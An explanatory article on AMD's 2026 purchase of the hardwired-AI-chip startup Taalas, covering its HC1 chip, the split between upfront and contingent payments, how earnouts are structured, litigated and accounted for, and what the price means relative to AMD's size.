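# AMD's purchase of Taalas for up to $2.9 billion: the price, the contingent payments and the investors' returns

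## The two companies and the sale

Taalas is a Toronto company that designs computer chips for artificial intelligence. Each chip runs a single AI model, which is built into the circuitry. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), one of the largest American chip companies, agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and completed the purchase on 17 November. AMD will pay up to about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, but it will owe nearly half of that only if certain conditions are met.

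AMD, based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors and pays other companies to manufacture them. It sells central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer's programs, as Ryzen for personal computers and EPYC for servers. It also designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images and later found that they suited AI. AMD's AI GPUs are called Instinct. Its newest product, Helios, is a full server rack that combines Instinct GPUs with EPYC CPUs. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were among the first customers to run Helios, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. AMD also has smaller product lines, such as the chips for test equipment, aerospace and defense listed in its second-quarter results (AMD, 2026).

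AMD now gets most of its revenue from data center products. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $13.38 billion, of which $8.55 billion came from data center products and $3.72 billion from PCs and gaming, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*. The maximum price for Taalas, $2.9 billion, is a little over a fifth of that quarter's revenue.

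Three engineers who had worked at AMD founded Taalas in 2023. *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (Scott, 2026) lists them as Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive; Lejla Bajic, the chief operating officer; and Drago Ignjatovic, the chief technology officer. Ljubisa Bajic became architect and senior manager of AMD's chips that combine a CPU and a GPU. He then spent a year at Nvidia, AMD's main rival in GPUs, and returned to AMD as a director of chip design before leaving to co-found Tenstorrent, another Toronto company making AI chips. At various times he was Tenstorrent's chief executive, technology chief and president. Ignjatovic took over Ljubisa Bajic's job at AMD and followed him to Tenstorrent some months later.

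Taalas raised about $220 million from investors but stayed small. When it unveiled its first chip in February 2026, Bajic wrote in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that a staff of 24 had brought the chip out after spending only $30 million.

### A chip built around one model

An AI language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally don't change afterward. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. The model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the processor has to go through practically all the weights again for each new token.

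On a GPU this means moving a lot of data between chips. The weights sit in separate memory chips beside the processor, because the densest and cheapest kind of memory needs a different manufacturing process. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta has made freely available, has about 8 billion weights. In the common 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so the whole set takes 16 gigabytes. To write 230 tokens a second for one user, a GPU must therefore move about 3.7 terabytes from memory to the processor every second. The circuits that do the arithmetic spend much of their time waiting for this data.

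Taalas makes hardwired chips, which have the weights built in, so they don't have to be fetched from memory for each calculation. Bajic argues that this also removes much of the expense of an AI server, because the chip doesn't need stacks of fast memory, the elaborate packaging that joins them to the processor, or liquid cooling. The system still needs some ordinary memory for data that changes between requests, such as the text of the conversation.

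The first such chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas lists its area as 815 square millimeters, which is very large for a single chip, and its transistor count as 53 billion. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, even counting every transistor on the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes it on a 6-nanometer process, which is several generations old.

Taalas says its HC1 chip generates about 17,000 tokens, or roughly 13,000 words, per second for a single user. The company said in February that this was 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 GPU, at a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The lead is smaller over Cerebras and Groq, which also design chips for fast inference. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and about 600 for Groq on the same model.

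These numbers are impressive, but there are reasons to be careful with them. Taalas measured both its own chip and the Nvidia chips; only the figures for the other rivals came from an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. The figures also show speed for one user, the measure that suits HC1 best. A GPU can fetch a weight once and apply it to many users' requests together, so its total output is far greater than its speed for any one of them. The chips were also not running quite the same model, because Taalas compressed the weights to 3-bit and 6-bit numbers to fit the model on its chip. Bajic concedes that the answers are somewhat worse than a GPU's as a result. The second generation, HC2, is to use a standard 4-bit format.

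The power figure is even less certain. People often say HC1 uses around 200 watts, but Taalas lists only a 2.5-kilowatt server and gives no wattage for the chip. The 200-watt figure appears in a reader's comment on *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)*, a discussion thread that sidnarsipur started. It is an outsider's estimate, which the reader qualified with "presumably". It could be right, since a 2.5-kilowatt server could run about twelve such chips.

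The buyer of a hardwired chip cannot switch to a better model later, as the owner of a GPU can. HC1 will run Llama 3.1 8B for as long as it works. Its owner can still change how much text the model takes into account and add low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tune a model for a particular task. Notebookcheck compares HC1 to the chips that took over cryptocurrency mining, which are extremely efficient at one job and useless for any other.

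How much this matters depends on how quickly and cheaply Taalas can make the next chip. A chip is a stack of more than a hundred patterned layers, and Taalas says that only two of them change from one model to the next, so most of the design and factory preparation would carry over. Bajic claims that the company can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. SiliconANGLE reports the two months as the time to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, which is a weaker claim because manufacturing then takes weeks or months more. Either would be fast for the chip industry. But AI developers replace their models often, and a customer would need to be confident that a model will stay in use long enough to justify buying chips that can run nothing else.

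The other open question is model size. Llama 3.1 8B was an old and modest model when HC1 came out, and Bajic wrote that it was "clearly not on the leading edge". Taalas chose it because it was small and easy to obtain. According to SiliconANGLE, HC2 is designed for models with about 20 billion weights. The leading models are many times larger, and Taalas would presumably have to spread one across multiple chips. In February, Bajic planned to have a leading-edge model running on HC2 by the winter. When AMD agreed to buy the company, the chip Taalas had shown publicly was a demonstration, and the commercially important one was still to come.

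### Why AMD wanted it

AMD (2026) said it was buying Taalas because inference is one of the fastest-growing parts of the AI market and is splitting into different kinds of work. The announcement said Taalas would add "differentiated inference technology" and engineering expertise to AMD's range. Vamsi Boppana, who runs AMD's AI group, said the aim was to let customers choose the right kind of chip for each job.

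AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at a product event in July that no single kind of chip suits every purpose. She also predicted that GPUs would keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*). The purchase therefore does not mean that AMD expects hardwired chips to replace its GPUs. Also in July, AMD agreed to bring Cerebras's chips into its own systems. Taalas looks like a similar addition, except that AMD would own it.

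AMD plans to add Taalas's technology to its line of AI processors and to develop complete systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. The plan also includes the Helios racks, EPYC processors and ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs. A natural arrangement would be to run the newest and largest models on GPUs, and widely used models that seldom change on hardwired chips. That would fit what Su said in July, but AMD has not described the split in those terms, and it gave no product names or dates when it announced the purchase.

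*AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum, argues that AMD is also buying the two-month design cycle and the founding team. This seems plausible because HC1 itself has little future as a product, given the model built into it. The value lies in the method for making its successors, and much of that method depends on the knowledge of a few people who have worked together for a long time. AMD therefore has to worry about whether the next chip will work and whether the engineers will stay.

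### From agreement to completion

AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it had reached a definitive agreement to buy Taalas. Such an agreement binds both sides to the sale but does not yet transfer the company. The headline of the press release was "AMD Acquires Taalas", and several news outlets followed it, although AMD did not yet own the company. AMD did not disclose the price.

Ownership passes at closing, when the first part of the price also falls due. Before then, the parties have to satisfy the contract's conditions, which AMD described only as "customary closing conditions and regulatory approvals". On 3 November, during AMD's quarterly call with financial analysts, Su said she expected the deal to close by the end of the year, Kovar reported. AMD disclosed the price the same month in its Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that a US listed company files with the Securities and Exchange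 Commission. On 17 November AMD announced that the purchase was complete, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. The process had taken 103 days.

It is unclear which authorities examined the deal. AMD named no agency in August, and 박 mentions none in reporting the completion. AMD would have had to notify Canada's federal government, because the Investment Canada Act requires this of any foreign company that takes control of a Canadian business. The government can examine any such purchase for risks to national security. It is also unclear whether the government went on to a fuller review, or whether the deal needed clearance from the American antitrust authorities, who exempt some purchases of foreign companies that do little business in the United States. The completion suggests that AMD had obtained the approvals its contract required.

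### What is owed, and when

Closing settled who owns Taalas. It did not settle what AMD will pay in the end, because the price has two parts.

AMD owes an upfront payment of about $1.5 billion at closing, which the sellers keep even if every future Taalas chip fails. It owes the contingent payment, which lawyers and bankers usually call an earnout, only if stated conditions are met after the sale. The contingent payment is at most about $1.4 billion.

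Contracts often tie such payments to milestones, which are defined events such as producing a working chip or reaching a certain amount of sales. In a hypothetical deal, a buyer pays $100 million at closing and promises $50 million more if the seller's next chip passes an agreed test within two years. Newspapers would probably call this a $150 million deal, but the sellers receive the full amount only if the chip passes in time. If it passes a month late, they may get only the first $100 million, unless the contract allows for delay or part payment.

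## The price and how it is divided

AMD did not disclose the price for about three months. Its shares rose about 1.5% after the August announcement, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the deal. At a market value of around $800 billion, a 1.5% rise is worth about $12 billion, several times the most AMD could pay for Taalas. AMD's shares also often move by more than that in a day for unrelated reasons.

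AMD disclosed the price in its Form 10-Q for the third quarter, which ended on 26 September. The figures of $2.9 billion and $1.4 billion are rounded and come from 박's summary of the filing for the Korean news site iNews24. The filing itself may set out the terms more fully.

A company of AMD's size must file its quarterly report within 40 days of the quarter's end, so AMD's deadline was 5 November. The purchase closed twelve days after that deadline. The $2.9 billion was therefore what AMD expected the contract to cost, and the final amount may differ somewhat.

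### The upfront and contingent parts

The upfront payment is about $1.5 billion, calculated by subtracting the published contingent payment from the published maximum price. Because both figures are rounded, the true amount could be anywhere from $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion. The contingent payment makes up about 48% of the maximum price.

AMD might pay $1.5 billion, $2.9 billion or something in between, depending on conditions that are not public. If the contract makes the contingent payment all or nothing, only the two extremes are possible. If it attaches separate sums to separate conditions, AMD could pay half of the contingent amount, for a total of $2.2 billion.

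Most headlines omit this qualification. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) says in Turkish that AMD bought Taalas for about $2.9 billion. The headline on 박's article also gives the full amount, in won, although the article itself explains the contingent part. If Taalas misses every condition, such headlines will have overstated the price by more than 90%.

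The deal is worth more than the $1.5 billion upfront payment, because AMD may also owe the sellers up to $1.4 billion. The sellers presumably accepted a smaller upfront payment because they thought they had some chance of collecting the rest. The present value of the contingent payments depends on how likely each condition is to be met and how long the sellers must wait.

### Cash and stock

박 doesn't say how much of the price is cash and how much is stock, or whether the contingent payment would come in cash, stock or both. The split affects how much the sellers receive, because the value of the shares can change.

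The final price of an acquisition can differ from the advertised one, as it did when AMD bought ZT Systems, which designed and built servers, in March 2025. CRN's *AMD Paid $36M On Smaller Acquisitions This Year* still called it a $4.9 billion deal that autumn, but AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter puts the total at $4.4 billion, made up of $3.2 billion in cash, $860 million in AMD shares and $361 million of contingent payment. AMD's shares fell by about 30% between the announcement of that deal and its closing, which would explain most of the difference if the contract fixed the number of shares. A missed target doesn't explain it, since AMD settled the contingent part after its conditions were fully met.

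Contracts can set the stock portion as a number of shares or as a dollar value. Suppose AMD owed Taalas's sellers $750 million in stock, half of the upfront payment, and its shares stood at $500 at signing, which works out to 1.5 million shares. If the contract fixes that number, the sellers would gain or lose $75 million if the share price rose or fell 10% before closing.

If the contract fixes the value instead, the sellers receive $750 million of stock at closing, and the number of shares depends on the share price. AMD would issue about 1.67 million shares at $450 each, or about 1.36 million at $550. AMD's existing shareholders bear the effect of price changes, because every new share slightly reduces their fraction of the company. Contracts often use an average price over several days so that one unusual day doesn't determine the number of shares, and some also limit how far the number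 or the value can move.

AMD's share price has been volatile enough for this to matter. It closed at $517.41 on 8 July, about four weeks before the signing, according to Equibles, a website that compiles company filings. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) reports that it fell 10.88% on 30 October to close at $504.80, then closed at $466.84 on 2 November, the next trading day. Over those two days, the 1.5 million shares in the example would have fallen from about $850 million to $700 million.

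None of these dates is the day of signing or closing, so the prices can't show whether Taalas's sellers gained or lost between the two. The price on 17 November could also have been quite different from the one on 2 November, because AMD published its quarterly results on 3 November. EconoTimes reported that option prices implied a move of roughly 9% by the following day.

After closing, the sellers bear any change in the value of their shares until they sell them. They may not be able to sell immediately, because buyers usually issue shares privately when they acquire a startup, and US rules generally bar public resale of such shares for six months unless the company registers them. If AMD also pays the contingent part in stock, the choice between a fixed number of shares and a fixed value matters even more, because the share price has longer to move before each payment.

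AMD used repurchased shares for ZT Systems. It retired the rest of those in the second quarter of 2026 and held none on 27 June, so the shares for Taalas are probably new. Even if AMD paid the full $2.9 billion in stock at the 2 November price, it would issue only about 6.2 million shares, less than 0.4% of the 1.63 billion already outstanding.

### Adjustments at closing

The amount paid at closing is rarely exactly the agreed price. The two sides commonly value the business as if it had no cash and no debt, then adjust for the cash and debt it has at closing. Cash adds to the payment because the buyer gets to keep it. Debt and unpaid bills from the seller's lawyers and bankers reduce it. For example, if the agreed price is $1.5 billion and the company has $100 million in cash, $20 million in debt and $30 million in unpaid fees, the sellers receive $1.55 billion.

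Whether any such adjustment applies to Taalas is not public. AMD mentioned none in August, and neither does 박 in describing the filing. An adjustment for cash seems the most likely to make a difference. Taalas raised $169 million in February, CBINEWS reported, and by then it had spent only $30 million to bring out its first chip. It could have had more than $100 million left at closing, depending on how much it had spent on HC2. If the contract adds this cash to the price, the sellers would get it on top of the upfront payment, unless the $2.9 billion already allows for it.

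Taalas's cash would also make the purchase look smaller in AMD's cash-flow statement, which reports spending on acquisitions after subtracting the cash held by the acquired companies. The figure in the next statement will therefore differ from the amount the sellers received, and it will exclude any shares that AMD issued to them.

Another common adjustment is for working capital, which is roughly a company's inventory and unpaid customer bills minus what it owes its suppliers. The two sides agree on a normal level beforehand and settle the difference once they have final figures, often months later. In the first half of 2026, AMD paid a $243 million working-capital adjustment on the sale of a business, apparently ZT's manufacturing arm, which it sold in October 2025. The adjustment for Taalas is probably small, because a design company that has shown only a demonstration chip shouldn't have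 much inventory or many unpaid customer bills.

Buyers also often hold back a small part of the upfront payment for a year or so, in case something the sellers told them about the company proves false. If AMD did this, the sellers would receive some of the $1.5 billion after closing, but that money would not depend on how well Taalas's chips perform.

Staff share awards mainly affect who gets the money. Startups often pay employees partly in options, which give them the right to buy shares at a set price. If an employee can buy at $1 and the company sells for $10 a share, each option is worth $9. The buyer often replaces awards that employees haven't yet earned with awards in its own shares, which they earn by staying at the company.

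It is unclear whether the $2.9 billion includes replacement awards of this kind. If it does, less of the price goes to Taalas's investors, and AMD may have to record part of the price as staff pay. That part could be significant because much of Taalas's value lies in its engineers.

### The price compared with AMD's size

AMD's market value was about $762 billion, based on 1.63 billion shares at the 2 November price. AMD had total assets of $84.5 billion on 27 June, including $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its net profit for the third quarter was $2.43 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026).

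| Measure of AMD's size | Amount | Upfront payment as a share | Maximum price as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, 2 November | $762 billion | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Total assets, 27 June | $84.5 billion | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Cash and short-term investments, 27 June | $13.1 billion | 11% | 22% |
| Net profit, third quarter | $2.43 billion | 62% | 119% |

The purchase is tiny beside AMD's market value, but the maximum price is more than AMD earned in a quarter. AMD could have paid all of it from the cash and investments it held in June, so it used stock by choice. Paying in shares leaves more cash for other purposes and gives the founders and engineers a reason to care how AMD does.

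AMD made a larger purchase the same autumn, announcing in September that it would buy World Labs, which develops AI models of physical space, for about $8.2 billion, all in stock. That is nearly three times the maximum price for Taalas. Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover* reports that the World Labs deal has also closed.

AMD's size also helps to explain why it could announce the Taalas deal without a price. American listed companies must promptly report a contract outside their ordinary business if it is material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. There is no fixed percentage for materiality. Once a purchase is complete, a company must file a separate report if the price exceeds 10% of its total assets or if the acquired business passes certain other size tests. For AMD, 10% of total assets was about $8.4 billion in June, almost three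 times the maximum price for Taalas. However, a quarterly report must cover material changes in a company's need for cash, which is probably why AMD disclosed the price in one.

AMD has sometimes been more open about smaller deals. When AMD (2024) announced that it would buy Silo AI, a Finnish AI laboratory, it gave the price as about $665 million in cash. The upfront payment for Taalas is more than twice that. But CRN reported that in 2025 AMD disclosed $36 million of minor acquisitions only in a quarterly filing, without naming the companies.

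AMD gave no reason for leaving out the Taalas price in August. It may not have wanted other startups to know what it was willing to pay, particularly if it was already negotiating with World Labs.

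## What the contingent payments depend on

AMD may owe Taalas's former owners up to about $1.4 billion more, but the conditions for payment are unclear. 박 mentions conditions without specifying any, and gives no deadline or recipient. The quarterly report itself may give more detail, although AMD has been vague about such terms before. When it announced the purchase of ZT Systems in 2024, it said only that up to $400 million depended on "certain post-closing milestones".

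The "conditions" could be that a chip passes a test or that the engineers stay for three years. The second would have little to do with whether anyone buys the chips. The money could go to all of Taalas's shareholders or mainly to its staff.

### Why the two sides might want an earnout

An earnout lets a buyer and a seller agree on a price when they disagree about the future. Suppose AMD owes the $1.4 billion only if Taalas's next chip works, which the sellers think is 80% likely and AMD thinks is 40% likely. Before discounting for the wait, the promise is worth $1.12 billion to the sellers, while AMD expects it to cost $560 million. With the $1.5 billion upfront payment, the sellers value the deal at $2.62 billion and AMD expects to pay $2.06 billion.

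Suppose the sellers would refuse anything below $2.5 billion and AMD would pay no more than $2.2 billion, so no fixed price would satisfy both. With the earnout, the sellers expect to receive $120 million more than their minimum, and AMD expects to pay $140 million less than its maximum. At least one side is wrong about the odds, but they can sign the deal without agreeing on them.

The arrangement also helps a buyer who understands the technology less well than the people who built it. Suppose AMD had offered the sellers a choice between this deal and a flat $2.1 billion. Sellers who gave the chip a 20% chance would value the earnout deal at only $1.78 billion and take the flat price. They would prefer the earnout only if they put the chance above about 43%. Taalas's owners accepted nearly half the price in contingent form, which is weak evidence that they were confident, since they may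 never have had a good flat offer.

The sellers' 80% estimate is probably too high because they give up control at closing. If the chip has an 80% chance of working with proper funding, and AMD has a 75% chance of funding it properly, the overall chance is 60% and the promise is worth $840 million. Discounting that at 10% a year for a two-year wait reduces it to about $694 million.

An earnout also moves risk from AMD to sellers who may be less able to bear it. AMD could lose $1.4 billion without much trouble, whereas a founder may have most of their savings in the company. A founder might sensibly prefer a smaller certain sum even while believing that the chip will work. The usual justification is that the risk gives founders a reason to make the chip succeed, but this doesn't apply to most outside investors, who can't affect the result.

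AMD has also sold a business partly in exchange for a contingent payment. It reported a price of $3.0 billion for the sale of a subsidiary to Sanmina, an electronics manufacturer. Sanmina was to pay $2.4 billion of that in cash at closing, plus some shares, so the contingent part was less than a fifth of the total. Taalas's owners took on proportionally much more of the risk than AMD did in that sale.

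Contracts to buy technology companies mostly tie contingent payments to four kinds of condition, often combining several: technical milestones, product launches or customer orders, revenue, and continued employment. Any of the four could be in the Taalas contract, and the discussion below of how they might apply is analysis.

### Technical milestones

AMD pays for a technical milestone when engineers show that something works. For a chip company, that could mean finishing a design, receiving working samples from the factory, or running a certain model at a certain speed. Taalas's engineers have more influence over these results than over sales, but they depend on AMD for money and on TSMC to make the chips.

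Sellers would like the contingent payment to fall due at tape-out, which is easy to verify but happens before anyone knows whether the chip works. A buyer would rather wait until a customer has run the chip for some months.

The deadline matters too, and Taalas's design method makes it hard to judge how much time is enough. Engineers may be able to fix a fault quickly if it lies in the two layers that change with each model, but a fault in the shared design, which is new in HC2, could take much longer.

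A milestone based on speed alone would be a mistake for AMD. Engineers with $1.4 billion at stake could reach a speed target by compressing the weights further than they did on HC1, making the model's answers worse. The contract would also need a quality test, such as a limit on how much accuracy the model can lose compared with the same model on a GPU.

A contract would also need to define success for much larger models. HC2 is designed for about 20 billion weights, so a model with a trillion, as some of the bigger open models have, would need around 50 chips. Each chip would hold a different part of the model, so it would need its own version of the custom layers. The chips would also have to pass data to one another fast enough to preserve the speed advantage. One working HC2 chip would show that the manufacturing method works at that size, but not that the 50-chip system works. A contract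 could reasonably set a separate payment for each.

Naming a particular model in the contract is risky for both sides, because the model might be obsolete by the time the chip is ready. AMD would then owe money for a chip nobody wants, or the engineers would spend months on it just to earn the payment. Defining the milestone by model size avoids some of this risk.

The work may also get easier for reasons unrelated to Taalas. Futurum argues that AI agents working with chip-design software are sharply reducing the cost of starting a new design. If so, a target that looked difficult in August 2026 could be routine two years later, and AMD would be paying extra for progress that its competitors can get from the same software.

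### Product launches and customers

A buyer that cares more about products than prototypes can make the payment depend on a launch, a first order or a certain number of chips delivered. These conditions protect AMD if the chip works in the laboratory but never sells. They are riskier for the sellers, because AMD decides what to launch and when.

According to SiliconANGLE, the Toronto team was to join Boppana's AI group when the deal closed, so Taalas's chips will compete with AMD's other AI projects for engineers and factory capacity. AMD could delay the chips for a sound business reason, such as a shortage of manufacturing capacity for its GPUs, and the sellers would still miss a launch deadline.

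It may also be hard to say what counts as a Taalas product, because AMD plans to combine the technology with its own. If a future Instinct product has a hardwired section beside its GPU, the sellers would say that AMD has launched their technology, but AMD might argue that the product is a GPU. A careful contract would cover any product that uses Taalas's designs or patents.

Neither side can make customers buy. Developers of leading models usually keep their weights secret, and would have to hand them over before Taalas could build them into a chip. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but its users can switch to a newer model at any time.

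### Revenue

Revenue looks like the most objective measure, because AMD has to keep accounts anyway, and it comes closest to what a buyer wants from a purchase. But Taalas is starting from a demonstration chip, so the sellers would need several years to reach any large revenue target. If AMD began selling a product in late 2027, the first full year of sales would end in late 2028.

Taalas's revenue would be fairly simple to measure if AMD ran it as a separate business, but it is much harder to measure if AMD sells Taalas chips together with its other products, as it apparently intends to. For example, a server rack might have a list price of $1 million, including $200,000 for Taalas chips, and a customer might negotiate a 20% discount and pay $800,000. If AMD spreads the discount evenly, the Taalas chips bring in $160,000. If it applies the whole discount to them, they bring in nothing. AMD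 receives $800,000 either way, so the contract needs a rule for how much of it counts as Taalas revenue.

A sharp threshold also lets a small difference in sales decide the whole payment. If AMD owes $500 million once sales reach $1 billion, then sales of $990 million earn the sellers nothing, and a single late delivery could lose them the full amount. On a sliding scale that rose steadily from zero at $500 million of sales to the full payment at $1 billion, the same $990 million would earn them $490 million.

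Some contracts base the payments on profit, which is worse for the sellers because the buyer decides how much of its research, management and marketing costs to charge to the acquired business. A large enough charge can eliminate the profit.

### Continued employment

A payment can also depend on whether particular people still work for the buyer on a certain date, which is easy to check. Because the buyer could otherwise avoid paying by dismissing them, these contracts usually let employees keep the money if they are dismissed without good cause. The contracts are less effective against an employee who stays until the payment date but does very little.

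AMD has good reason to worry about keeping the Taalas team, because Ljubisa Bajic has already left AMD twice. In its August announcement, AMD mentioned "retaining and growing Canadian talent", but companies say similar things in most acquisitions, and the phrase doesn't show that any payment depends on employees staying.

Ontario bans most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The ban exempts top executives and people who sell a business and then work for the buyer, so AMD could probably have obtained such an agreement from Taalas's founders. It could not have obtained one from most of the engineers, which makes money more important for keeping them.

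Buyers normally require continued employment only for payments to the employees themselves, because a venture fund would not want to lose its share of $1.4 billion when an engineer resigns. AMD would generally have to record payments with this condition as staff pay instead of part of the purchase price.

### How hard AMD has to try

All these conditions except employment depend partly on AMD's effort, and the earnout itself can give AMD a reason to reduce that effort. Suppose a hardwired chip would cost $200 million to finish and bring AMD $1 billion. Without an earnout, AMD would gain $800 million by finishing it. If finishing it triggered a $1.4 billion payment, AMD would lose $600 million. With a $300 million payment, AMD would still gain $500 million, which is one reason to divide a large earnout into smaller ones.

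Sellers ask the buyer to promise a certain level of effort, commonly "commercially reasonable efforts", which contracts define in different ways. Some compare the buyer's effort with what it does for its own similar products, and others with what similar companies would do. A comparison with AMD's own products would be demanding if the standard were Instinct, and much less so if it were a minor product line. Sellers can also ask for a minimum budget or number of engineers, which is easier to enforce but commits the buyer to a plan that may stop making sense.

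Buyers prefer to keep full control and promise only not to sabotage the earnout. Delaware's courts, which hear many American merger disputes, enforce such limited promises as written. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court ruled on a deal in which the British defense company Qinetiq had bought a small technology firm for $40 million, plus up to $40 million more depending on revenue. Qinetiq had promised not to act with the intent of reducing the earnout. The firm missed the target, and the sellers argued that Qinetiq should have known its decisions would hurt sales. The court ruled that such knowledge was not enough to breach the contract, which prohibited only actions intended to reduce the earnout. The sellers had asked for broader protection during the negotiations but did not get it.

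Contracts can also make the payment due immediately if the buyer sells the business or shuts it down. Without such a term, Taalas's sellers could end up depending on a new owner with little interest in the chips. They may also have negotiated a right to regular progress reports, since otherwise they would struggle to tell whether AMD was keeping its promises.

### Johnson & Johnson and Auris Health

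Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, is an example of how contingent payments can go wrong. J&J paid $3.4 billion in cash in 2019 and promised up to $2.35 billion more, tied to ten milestones. Eight required regulators to clear the robots for particular uses, and two depended on sales. The contingent part was about 41% of the maximum price, compared with 48% for Taalas.

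Several of the milestones concerned iPlatform, a robot that Auris was still developing. J&J promised to put as much effort into iPlatform as into its own priority devices. But J&J already had a competing robot, Verb, and soon after the purchase it set up a contest between the two, called Project Manhattan. Auris's engineers had to prepare for the contest when they should have been working toward the milestones. J&J then merged the two programs, so the engineers also had to combine the machines, and J&J missed the iPlatform milestones.

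The sellers sued in 2020. In September 2024 Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that J&J had not made the effort it promised, and awarded them more than $1 billion. She also found that J&J had committed fraud by presenting a separate $100 million milestone, for a lung procedure, as nearly certain while concealing safety problems with a device the procedure needed.

J&J appealed, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the decision. It reversed the part about one iPlatform milestone, which called for a type of Food and Drug Administration clearance called a 510(k). The agency had later required a different route. Will had held that J&J had an unwritten duty to pursue the new route, but the Supreme Court said the two sides could have foreseen the problem and dealt with it in the contract. It sent the case back to recalculate damages.

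Like J&J, AMD has its own products that compete with those of the company it is buying. It could decide that a new Instinct GPU serves customers well enough, or move Taalas's engineers onto a combined design that takes longer than the one they had planned. Neither decision would necessarily break the contract. J&J lost mainly because it had made an unusually strong promise, and AMD may have made a weaker one or none.

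The ruling on the 510(k) milestone may be just as relevant to a chip company. If a contract requires one chip that runs a model with 20 billion weights, and the engineers find that two smaller chips run it better, the sellers might have created a successful product and still have no right to the payment.

Buyers also win some of these cases. In April 2024 the same Delaware trial court ruled for the drug company Cephalon, which had paid $250 million for another firm and promised up to $400 million more if it developed a treatment successfully. Cephalon abandoned one use of the drug. The court decided that a similar company could reasonably have done the same, so Cephalon had kept its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts.

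These decisions would apply directly only if Delaware law governs the Taalas contract, and it is not known whether it does. AMD is a Delaware corporation, but Taalas is based in Ontario. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Bhasin v. Hrynew* in 2014 that both sides must be honest with each other in carrying out a contract. That duty would prevent AMD from lying to the sellers about its progress, but would not by itself require AMD to put their payment ahead of its own business interests. The contract may also send disputes to a private arbitrator, in which case the public might never hear of them.

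### How much sellers usually collect

On average, sellers collect much less than the maximum earnout. SRS Acquiom, which represents selling shareholders after acquisitions, reported in 2023 that buyers had paid about 21 cents of each dollar of potential earnout. The figure excludes life sciences, where drug and device approvals can take many years.

At that rate, Taalas's sellers would receive about $294 million of the $1.4 billion, and the whole purchase would cost AMD about $1.8 billion. This estimate is a useful correction to the headlines but a poor forecast, because SRS Acquiom's figure comes from the deals it handles, which are mostly far smaller, and averages over very different kinds of condition. The sellers could collect nearly all of the $1.4 billion if it depends mainly on engineers staying for a few years, but they might collect less than 21% if it depends on sales of a product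 that doesn't yet exist. The ZT Systems earnout paid out, but it was much smaller and is weak evidence about this one.

The low average also doesn't mean that buyers usually cheat, because some sellers knowingly accept difficult targets in return for a higher maximum price. The higher maximum costs the buyer little if it expects the sellers to miss the targets. A founder may also like being able to say that the company sold for $2.9 billion.

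## How AMD accounts for the contingent payments

AMD has to value the contingent payments long before anyone knows how much it will pay. It must follow ASC 805, the US accounting standard for business combinations, in which one company takes control of another business. The $1.4 billion in contingent payments could add more than $1 billion to the purchase price in AMD's accounts, or nothing, depending on terms that AMD has not made public.

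### Price or pay

A buyer first has to decide whether a contingent payment is part of the purchase price or pay for work done after the sale. The most important factor is whether a seller who leaves the company automatically loses the payment. If so, the payment is normally pay, according to Plante Moran's *How do earnouts affect the financial results of an acquired business* (2024).

An earnout can count partly as pay if some sellers must keep working for the company to receive it. *Consideration or Compensation?*, a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, describes an earnout that the buyer counts as part of the price. In a variation of the example, sellers who work for the company forfeit their share if they quit within 18 months. Their share becomes pay, while the other sellers' share remains part of the price. AMD could have split the Taalas earnout in the same way. If employees were due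 40% of it and only they had to stay, $560 million would be pay and $840 million would be part of the price.

If employees don't automatically forfeit the earnout when they leave, accountants look for other signs that it is pay rather than part of the purchase price. It is more likely to be pay if employees receive more per share than outside investors do, or if their salaries would be unreasonably low without it.

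When a contingent payment is part of the price, the buyer includes the payment's fair value on the closing date in the total. It divides that total among what it bought, such as cash, patents and developed technology. It records the remainder as goodwill, an asset that stays on the balance sheet unless the buyer later decides that it has lost value. AMD describes this method in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*).

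AMD has included pay in an announced price before. It bought Silo AI for $665 million in cash but recorded a purchase price of $553 million. AMD attributed the gap to closing adjustments, transaction costs and deferred cash compensation, but didn't give an amount for each. So some or all of the $1.4 billion for Taalas could be pay under ASC 805, even though the announced price of up to $2.9 billion includes it.

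### Liability or equity

A contingent payment that is part of the price can be a liability or equity. If it is a liability, AMD must re-estimate its fair value every quarter until the outcome is known, and any change raises or lowers profit. If it is equity, AMD records its value only once, according to Deloitte's *2.5 Business Combinations*.

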